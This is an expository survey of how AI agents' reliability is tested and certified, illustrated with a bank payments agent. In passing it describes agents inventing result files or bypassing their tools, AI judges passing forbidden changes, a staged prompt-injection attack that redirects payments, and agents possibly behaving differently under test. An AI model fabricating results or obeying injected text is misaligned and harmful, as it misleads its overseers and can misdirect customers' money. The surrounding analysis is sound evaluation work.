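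In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on variants of each question as well as repeats. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models, and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four variants four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure. If each answer had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the stricter figure would have been about 61%, so the errors must cluster in particular questions.

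The test does not estimate how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers solved 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the best models' single-try score. The benchmark also involves no tools and only one turn, so it provides little direct evidence about agents, but its design could be used to test them. For example, a tester could change the customer's name, the amount and the order of the fields in a failed payment, keep the cause of the failure the same, and check whether the agent still finds that cause every time.

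### Twelve metrics in four groups

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability. They found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and turned them into twelve metrics for agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

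**Consistency** has four metrics. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, and the metric means little without the success rate beside it.

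Two further metrics compare the agent's actions between runs. One compares the mix of action types, and the other their order, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the payments agent reads the customer's record before the rejection code in one run and after it in the next, it keeps a perfect score for the mix but loses points for the order. The fourth metric measures how consistent cost, time and the number of calls are between runs. It is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is 0.61.

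**Robustness** compares accuracy under a changed condition with accuracy under normal conditions:

robustness = min(accuracy when changed / normal accuracy, 1)

The three robustness metrics apply this formula to injected faults, to altered data formats and tool interfaces, and to reworded instructions. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded or failed. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent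 that reports 90% confidence on every payment and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.91, but an employee can't use its confidence to choose which drafts to check.

**Safety** has a metric for frequency and one for severity. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Harm severity looks only at tasks with a violation, gives each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation, and subtracts the average weight from 1. Together they give

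safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. Including that score in the average would raise the overall score of every agent they tested.

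The same reasoning applies to their own safety score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the one that causes a catastrophe in 1%. A certificate for the payments agent should therefore give the number of violations at each level of severity and the number of runs.

### What fifteen models scored

The published version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, use of files and several steps of reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page.

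| Metric | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
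| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. The overall trend should be read with some caution, because the formula can give high scores to agents that fail consistently. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, probably because it fails most tasks every time.

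GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but, according to Princeton, no more reliable. Both models came out in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

For bank A, the most worrying result is probably the most accurate agent's discrimination score of 0.54. The agent's confidence barely separates its successes from its failures, so the bank could not safely approve the confident drafts automatically and send only the doubtful ones to an employee. The most common violation on τ-bench, charging or refunding the wrong amount, is also directly relevant to the bank.

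The high scores for faults need more caution, because an agent could score close to 1.00 without being very good at recovering from them. The test triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, but the published code then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of calls.

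The researchers also corrected their formula. The earlier version gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all its runs agreed, so a task with four successes in five runs scored 0, where it now scores 0.36. They also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including online copies of the benchmark. A certificate that reports such a score therefore has to identify the versions of the test and formula used, or a buyer may mistake a correction for an improvement in the agent.

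### Repetition, rewording and faults together

Testing each condition separately can miss failures that appear only when several coincide. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposed measuring them together as a surface,

R(k, ε, λ)

R(k, ε, λ) is the average pass^k when the tester rewords tasks with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. R(1, 0, 0) is an ordinary benchmark score. At ε = 0.1, the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders constraints. At ε = 0.2, the tester also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and inserts corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong.

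The taxonomy has three groups of faults. Network faults are timeouts and dropped connections. Rate-limit faults range from a temporary refusal to a suspended account. Data faults are partial, empty or outdated responses and changes in the data's format. A retry can clear a timeout but not a suspended account, so an agent has to tell them apart. The agent succeeds if the system ends in the correct state, for example with a confirmed booking for the right passenger, whatever steps it took.

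The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. Each task was run twice in every setting, for a total of 960 episodes. Another 320 episodes tested individual fault types, bringing the total to 1,280. Both models are now old and the task set is small, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

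Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, and rewording combined with faults lowered it to 84.0%. The success rate was 93.8% with rate limits, which appeared to be the most damaging fault, and 96.3% with a mixture of faults. Each of these last two figures comes from 80 episodes, so the difference between them is only two episodes.

Gupta also claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the paper's data do not support this. The largest drop on the surface is 12.9 percentage points. The gaps between one success and two in a row range from zero to 12.5 points, depending on the type of task. Even as a proportion, the largest of these gaps, from 87.5% to 75%, is an overstatement of only about 17%. More repetitions might produce a gap of 20–40%, but Gupta never tested k above 2. The paper does quote a larger gap from τ-bench, where agents with 60% single-run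 success were consistent only 25% of the time. Gupta then advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but a bank should not use that as a conversion rule. The surface is still a useful way to lay out a test.

### Faults from real tool servers

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) took the faults they injected from reported problems. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which agents call tools. The team collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes.

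They distinguish six ways for a tool to fail. It can return an explicit error, a small mistake, a wrong value in a valid form, or data in an invalid form. It can also answer late or never answer. A failure is permanent if it lasts until someone repairs it, transient if it clears after one call, and intermittent if it comes and goes. Explicit errors made up about 70% of the reported failures, and 91% of the faults in the resulting test profile were permanent.

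The experiment had 1,350 runs. Two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, each ran in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: no intermediary software, intermediary software that did nothing, and the same software injecting faults. With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished without a timeout or crash, so a bank that monitored only whether runs finished would miss most of the damage.

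In some runs the agent bypassed its tools. In one, it was supposed to use a unit-conversion tool but did every conversion from memory, and an AI judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The agent also bypassed its tools in runs without faults. If a tester compares only the final draft with the right answer, a payments agent that guesses an account number from an old message may pass.

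The larger model kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference either way. The choice of framework seemed to matter more, though the evidence is suggestive at best because one framework received several times as many faults per run as the others.

Differences in the faults may explain much of the gap between this 60% drop and the near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton results. In the Princeton test, most faults disappear before the agent sees them, while in the test by Iannillo and colleagues, most last until someone repairs the tool. No agent can finish a task whose only tool is permanently broken, so part of the 60% probably reflects lost tools rather than poor handling. Iannillo and colleagues call their fault profile a stress test and advise against using it for certification, since people report persistent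 faults on GitHub more often than brief ones. A certificate's claim that an agent is "robust to faults" means little unless the certificate lists the faults, how long each lasted and what counted as a correct response.

### Repeated actions and recovery

The most dangerous fault for a payments agent may be a lost reply. Suppose the agent sends a draft to bank A's payment system, which saves it, but the confirmation never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the draft was saved. Trying again may create a second draft, but assuming that the first attempt worked would leave no draft in cases where it had failed.

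The standard defence against duplicates is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, each draft can carry an identifier, and the payment system can ignore a second request with the same one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this is enough. The study injected ten classes of fault, including crashes, lost responses, duplicate delivery and tampering with records, and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A separate record at the target, independent of the agent's software, showed what had actually happened.

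In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler designs repeated an action 117 times, while the full design never did. The full design recorded each action before sending it, used stable identifiers, and after a crash checked with the target whether the action had taken effect. When Xu switched off only that last check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an action the software could not determine whether the action had happened. A bank using that version would avoid double payments but would still have customers waiting for money.

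The full design had about one-seventh of the simplest design's throughput. It also does not mark an action complete without a saved record, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu caused record-saving to fail. A bank may prefer an unresolved action to an unrecorded payment, but it needs enough staff to resolve these cases.

The trials reuse only 24 constructed cases, and Xu built all the designs under comparison, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. The study also replayed stored model responses instead of running a model during the trials. This helps in comparing the designs, because they all received the same proposals and the differences came from the software around the model. A certificate that named only the model would miss those differences.

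### The same error, delivered differently

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied whether an agent retries, corrects its request or stops after an error. A temporary outage may call for a retry and an invalid argument for a correction, while a missing permission is a reason to stop and tell the user. They gave 13 open models the same errors but changed where the errors appeared in the conversation, whether the failed attempt stayed visible, and whether they included a sentence of guidance.

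When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six models retried after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into a separate note helped most models, but could make a model less likely to stop when an error was unrecoverable. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the error stayed in the tool's reply, but after only 2% when the software replaced the failed attempt with a note. It stopped after 100% when the software kept the failed attempt and added the same note in a new message.

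The researchers then built this last method into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, there was no measurable gain. The effect was limited partly because the software has to infer the kind of error from the error's text, and on ToolMaze it gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors.

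In a small trial closer to a bank's likely concerns, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new method, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the method, one model invented a result file in a third of its runs and another did so in half. Each model had only six tasks, so these rates are rough.

Advice to retry can be dangerous for payments. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled studies and warn that repeating a write or a payment may duplicate it. A supplier that tuned its agent to retry more often might raise its score on a fault benchmark but also send more duplicate drafts. A useful test therefore has to combine the two studies by delaying or losing the reply to a draft, and then checking what the agent does next and how many drafts exist afterwards.

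### A table for the payments agent

Agents can also fail in ways that don't involve tool faults. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. At bank A, a component failure might be a misread rejection code, an operational loop failure might be endless retries, and a conduct failure might be an attempt to release money without permission. A network or governance failure might begin when the agent hands a case to another agent without passing on a warning. One incident can involve several levels.

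The table below covers part of this for bank A, using invented numbers. For each kind of payment, a tester prepares 100 cases and runs each four times under each condition. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which all four runs ended correctly (pass^4). When a fault makes the task impossible, a run counts as correct if the agent stops and tells an employee.

| Kind of case | No fault | Reworded case | Short timeout | Lasting outage | Lost confirmation | Outdated record |
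|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped account number | 97 | 94 | 96 | 91 | 64 | 88 |
| Closed account | 98 | 96 | 97 | 93 | 90 | 71 |
| Fraud hold, which an employee must resolve | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| Card dispute, which the agent must refuse | 93 | 85 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The average of the 20 completed cells is 92, but bank B would want to look at the two weakest. When the agent corrects a mistyped account number and loses the confirmation, at least one of the four runs fails in 36 cases out of 100. With closed accounts, an outdated record leads to failure in 29 cases, perhaps because the agent assumes the old account is still open.

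The cells do not show severity. A duplicate draft and a missing draft each count as one failure, though the duplicate may lose the bank money and the missing draft may only cause a delay. The certificate would need to count duplicates, attempts to release money and other serious outcomes separately. Empty cells should stay visibly empty, because a relying party might otherwise read them as passes. The cells also do not show whether any of these results would hold at bank B or in the hospital's billing office.

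### One grade or a profile

There are practical reasons for a single grade. The hospital's billing office may have nobody who can interpret 24 cells, and a buyer comparing ten products needs some way to shorten the list. A profile that few buyers understand would also do little to fix the market for lemons. Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall score, but advise readers to look at the metrics that matter for their own use.

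In an overall score, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad one on another. On the Princeton results page, an agent with 27.6% accuracy and one with 46.7% have the same overall reliability of 0.76. That score would be almost no help to a bank choosing between them, because the less accurate agent does better on consistency and robustness, and the more accurate one does better on predictability.

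A grade also needs weights, and the right weights differ between relying parties. Suppose bank A loses one confirmation in 1,000 and bank B, with an older payment system, loses one in 50. The cell with 64 matters twenty times as much to bank B, before either bank considers what a duplicate would cost it. Each bank can apply its own weights if the certificate includes the results for each cell, but not if it gives only a grade, because the cell results can't be recovered from the grade.

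Using the lowest cell's score as the grade would stop strong results from hiding weak ones, but it works only if a standard fixes which cells every supplier must fill. Otherwise, a supplier could raise its grade by testing fewer faults, and adding a difficult test could lower it. The lowest score is also more likely to be low by chance when there are many cells with few cases in each.

On balance, the profile should be the certificate, and any grade should be a summary that a reader can trace back to it. A buyer could reasonably use grades to narrow a list of agents, but should look at the profile's cells before connecting an agent to a payment system.

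### Floors

Suppose that bank A sets minimum results of 90 for every cell in the "No fault" column and 80 for every other completed cell. The agent averages 92 but falls below the minimum in two cells. The supplier can repair the weakness, for example by giving each draft an identifier and having the agent check for an existing draft before it tries again. Or the supplier can narrow the claim and send closed-account cases to a clerk whenever the record may be out of date.

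Some actions, such as attempting to release money without approval, should fail the agent if they occur even once, however well it did elsewhere. A test can show that no such attempt occurred in the runs it covered. That result is stronger evidence about future runs when there are more test runs and when they closely resemble real use.

If the floors covered only errors, an agent could meet them by passing every case to a clerk. Pan and colleagues sensibly count a justified refusal as reliable behaviour, but somebody has to judge whether it was justified. In the sample table, handing a clerk an ordinary mistyped account number when no fault is present would count as a failure. Bank A might also set a minimum share of routine cases that the agent must finish without help.

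The level of a floor should depend on what happens after a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when a person reviews the work, but not when the agent acts alone. If bank A's employee actually checks each draft, a lower floor may be tolerable there than for the copy that releases payments itself. Nobody has established the right floor for either. A reasonable starting point would be to give experienced clerks the same cases, including those with outdated records, and see how many they get right.

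## How much a passed test proves

Suppose a tester gives bank A's agent 300 failed payments, and the agent never tries to release money without approval. An agent that tries this once in every 300 failed payments, on average, would still have a 37% chance of the same result.

A clean record does rule out high failure rates. If the agent fails on a share p of payments and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

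p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate above which an agent would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It is close to 3/n unless n is very small. The table converts this bound into failures for an agent that handles 10,000 payments a month.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Monthly failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
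| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column shows roughly how many failures bank A still can't rule out. It is not a forecast, since the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Ten surplus drafts a month might be acceptable with a careful reviewer, but ten unauthorised releases would not be. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. The supplier can't restore the old figure by fixing the fault and rerunning the same 300 payments, because it designed the fix around them, so the tester needs fresh ones.

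Passing a test can be strong evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. A result with no failures shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards a failure rate of one in 200 over one in 100, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

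### Where the test cases come from

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester runs 100 payments four times each, with no failures. If all 400 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.75%. If the four runs of each payment always gave the same result, the tester would have only 100 independent results, and the bound would be 3.0%. The actual bound is somewhere between the two. Variants written from a common template cause the same problem. Kaur estimates that 25 variants per template with a correlation of just 0.1 reduce the effective size of a test to about 29% of its nominal size.

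NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals, because a different set of questions might have given a different result. If bank A ran the same 100 payments a thousand times, it would learn a great deal about those payments but much less about next month's.

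The test cases must also be representative of real ones, which is most simply achieved by drawing them at random from the bank's recent failed payments. *Lumos* (2025), a certification method for language-model systems, includes the source of the cases in its claim. It specifies a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it and calculates a confidence interval for that distribution. A relying party can then at least see which population the result applies to.

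Adversarial scenarios deliberately break this assumption, because testers write them to find weaknesses. Suppose an agent resists hidden instructions in 3,000 invoices but mishandles one ordinary payment in 20 because the customer has changed their surname. Its success against the attacks puts no upper limit on its error rate for ordinary payments. Likewise, falling for 5% of attacks doesn't mean that an agent will mishandle 500 of 10,000 monthly payments, unless every payment is an attack. Even if attacks are generally harder than ordinary work, an agent that withstands them may still fail at the rest, because an obviously suspicious invoice may trigger a refusal that a dull one would not.

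Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

An expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each to the last response, has run one trial, not 100. That trial can still be very informative. If the expert's method succeeds against 90% of vulnerable agents and 10% of sound ones, then its failure against an agent is as strong evidence that the agent is sound as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that an agent's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To find the real percentages, a tester would have to try the method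 on agents already known to be vulnerable or sound.

Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then testing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. A certificate should report the two sets of results separately. Representative cases can be used to estimate a failure rate, provided the agent behaves the same when it recognises a test. Adversarial cases show which attacks the agent withstood.

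### Many attempts at the same attack

An attacker can also try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task. Testers often start the agent at each stage separately, because complete successes are too rare to observe. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. How many attempts can it make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%?

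At 97.5% confidence, the record supports up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. With a small success rate p at every stage and B attempts in total, the chance of completing all four stages is roughly B × p^4 if the agent restarts after each failure and (B × p)^4 / 24 if it keeps its progress.

The arithmetic can be adapted to an attack on bank A. The attacker might need to succeed at four stages: getting hidden text in front of the agent, getting the agent to change a stored account number, getting it to draft a payment to that account, and getting an employee to approve the draft. If the changed number stays in the record after a later stage fails, the attacker can try again without repeating the first two stages. A bank that restores the record after each rejected draft would therefore get more assurance from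 the same tests.

Even these limits assume that no stage is easier in real use than in the test, whatever happened before that stage. The test doesn't check this assumption. Suppose two stages each succeed 1% of the time, but always together, because both depend on the same hidden flaw. The chance that both succeed is then 1%, not the 0.01% it would be if the stages were independent.

### Pass marks

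Few agents would get through a long test of ordinary work without any failures, so a scheme may set a pass mark instead. With a mark of 95%, an agent needs 29 correct results out of 30, or 285 out of 300. These are the chances of reaching it:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 30 scenarios | Chance of passing with 300 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.13% |
| 93% | 37% | 10% |
| 95% | 55% | 57% |
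| 97% | 77% | 98% |

With 30 scenarios, nearly one in five agents with a true rate of 90% would pass, and almost a quarter of those at 97% would fail. With 300, both errors become uncommon, but no affordable test reliably separates 94% from 95%. Retakes make the short test less reliable. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 64% chance of passing at least once in five tries with fresh scenarios, so a certificate should state how many attempts the supplier made.

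*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. Suppose a certification body issues a pass only when it is 95% confident that the agent's true success rate exceeds 95%. Thirty scenarios could never be enough, because even a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate as low as 90.5%. A pass would require at least 59 runs without an error, or at least 292 correct out of 300. This rule protects bank B, but a supplier whose agent truly succeeds 97% of the time would pass the 300-run test only 45% of the time, and would otherwise have to pay for more runs.

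Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000–75,000 for a complex agent on a frontier model. A sequential test, which stops once there is enough evidence to pass or fail the agent, reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The tester has to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise a supplier could keep testing until its agent passed by luck.

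### The Trust Certificate and its pilot

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, combine a pass mark with requirements for the tests behind it. Their Trust Certificate for an agent is a record with six parts:

C = (E, S, R, V, t, sig)

E is the operational envelope, which consists of the agent's permitted actions, its domain, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. S is the set of test scenarios, R is the result of each one, V is the verdict and t is the time of certification. The signature, sig, links all of these to one version of the agent. The envelope resembles the operating boundary in the Agent Reliability Profile, but has no separate entry for the safeguards around the agent.

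An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is Approved. Between 80% and 95% it is Conditional, and an authorised person must review it before deployment. Below 80% it is Rejected, and the proposed software would block its deployment.

A valid certificate also has to meet four design requirements:

- **Completeness:** the scenarios test at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements.
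- **Freshness:** the certificate has a maximum age.
- **Version binding:** any change to the agent's code, the model or the ontology invalidates the certificate. An ontology here is a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules.
- **Non-transferability:** the certificate covers only the agent that the tester examined.

The pilot tested whether an ontology helps a language model write better test scenarios, not whether the certificate works. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of prompting the model in five combinations of industry and country across the United States and Vietnam. They ran each prompting method three times in each combination, which produced 60 suites of 30 scenarios, or 1,800 scenarios in total. They checked the suites against 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each combination, and against 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions.

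| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults that a scenario should reveal | Faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Full structured ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The full ontology gave the best coverage, 48.3%, but this is only about half the coverage needed to meet the completeness requirement. After correction for multiple comparisons, its lead was significant only over the method with invented users. It had the lowest fault-detection figures in the table, though the methods did not differ significantly in the faults their scenarios should reveal.

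The small size of the suites may explain part of the shortfall. The generation method calls for at least two scenarios per regulation, or 50 for 25 requirements, but each suite had 30. The researchers also withheld 30% of the ontology's regulatory rules from the model to avoid circular results. Larger suites would probably cover more, but the pilot does not show that they would reach 95%.

The team repeated the experiment with two other models writing the scenarios, for a total of 5,400. The ontology still led invented users by 11 points with Gemma 4 26B and 14 with Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 15 with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its coverage fell to 40% with Gemma and 30% with Qwen, yet the suites detected 51% of the planted faults with Gemma and 56% with Qwen, against 40% with Claude. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result gives reason to doubt that coverage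 measures how many faults a test will find.

Tuan and Sanyal report most of these weaknesses themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every suite, including its own. One person designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% mark, and nobody has yet compared either mark with the rate of real incidents.

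Full coverage would also prove less than it seems to, because a requirement counts as covered when a single scenario tests it. After one clean run, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. To lower that limit to 1% for each of 25 requirements, a tester would need 300 clean runs per requirement, or 7,500 in all.

An overall pass mark can also hide a serious failure. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, the researchers' agent for screening new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Two such misses in 40 scenarios would give a pass rate of 95%, and the verdict would be Approved. The certificate includes the individual results, so a relying party could find the misses if it read beyond the verdict.

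### AI judges as graders

These calculations assume that the tester can tell a success from a failure. The bank's logs should show whether the agent tried to release money, but it is often harder to tell whether the agent found the right cause of a failed payment. With thousands of runs to grade, the tester may leave the decision to an AI judge, a model that reads the record of a run and returns pass or fail.

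*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares graders on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. When the main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. Im and a colleague also graded 120 conversations by hand on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. After weighting the results to represent the full set, they estimated that the judge had wrongly passed about 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%.

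In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. GPT-4.1 mini gave all 11 conversations a passing grade, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of them. When also given the policy document, Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

A simple rule that uses no AI caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had happened. It doesn't check whether an expected change was the correct one, so it missed 29 of the 53 conversations with some error in what the agent changed or left alone. For the payments agent, a tester should use rules like this for every question the database can answer, and use the judge only for the rest.

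Judges did better in two other studies. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with human graders on 96% of 941 decisions. In *ShellBench* (2026), whose criteria are short true-or-false statements, the judge agreed with people on 89.9% of decisions, though it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had marked as failed. Judges may do better with narrow questions than with "was this handled correctly?", but the three studies also used different models and tasks.

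A judge that overlooks failures weakens a clean record. If it catches a share s of real failures, the upper bound becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

If the judge catches only half of the violations, 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 2% on the violation rate, not 1%. When Im gave GPT-4.1 mini the full transcripts, it caught one of the 11 forbidden changes. With that catch rate, the bound would be about 11%, although 11 cases are too few to measure the catch rate well.

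Pass rates need a similar correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

true rate = (reported rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

where q1 is the share of correct results that the judge passes and q0 the share of incorrect results that it fails. If a judge passes every correct draft and half of the wrong ones, a reported 95% means a true rate of 90%.

The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from cases that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. The method in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in the pass mark. Suppose a certification body wants to show that fewer than 5% of drafts are wrong. People grade 100 drafts as wrong and 200 as correct, and the judge flags 85 of the wrong drafts and 16 of the correct ones. The judge then grades 3,000 new drafts. If exactly 5% of these were wrong, the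 judge would flag about 11.9% of them. To keep the risk of a false certificate at 5%, the method allows at most 8.7% to be flagged. Even a perfect agent would have about 8% of its drafts flagged, so only an agent with a true failure rate below about 1% is likely to pass. With 2,000 hand-graded correct drafts instead of 200, the limit rises to 10.5%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3%.

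Thousands of judged runs therefore cannot replace a good set of human grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against applying one set of error rates to several models, because a judge's accuracy can differ between models.

### What formal and probabilistic guarantees would add

Model checking, a common way to prove properties of software, explores every state a system can reach. Bhardwaj considers this infeasible for agents built on language models, because natural language gives them an effectively infinite number of states. Proving properties of the ordinary software around the model is more realistic. Bank A's supplier might prove that the payment system never releases money without a valid approval, whatever the agent sends it. The proof would cover only that rule, not the quality of the drafts.

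It also matters that the check is ordinary software rather than another model. Im tested safeguards in which a second model reviewed each change before it went through, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one case the reviewing model rejected a legitimate order change because the safeguard showed it only the first 800 characters of a record, and the order's status appeared 950 characters in.

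Tuan and Sanyal describe five levels of assurance: simulation, probabilistic bounds, live monitoring, proofs over a limited number of steps, and proofs over any number of steps. Their pilot is at the simulation level, and they accept that proofs may be impractical for complex agents. Live monitoring suits rules such as "if a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a report". In practice the rule needs a deadline, because without one the agent could still file the report later, so a log can't show that it has broken the rule.

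Probabilistic methods combine test results with formal rules. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), an engineer tests a component, such as a tool that removes personal data, and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. Formal rules then carry that bound through the steps of the agent's run. The result depends on whether failures tend to occur together. Suppose tests show that the agent gets at most 1% of account numbers wrong and that a second model misses at most 10% of planted errors. Multiplying these rates suggests that at most 0.1% of drafts contain an unnoticed error, but only if the second model catches the agent's own errors as reliably as planted ones. If both run on the same underlying model, they may misread the same records, and the safe upper bound is still 1%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally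 Required* (2026) warns about such shared failures and says that testers must re-estimate the probabilities when the model changes.

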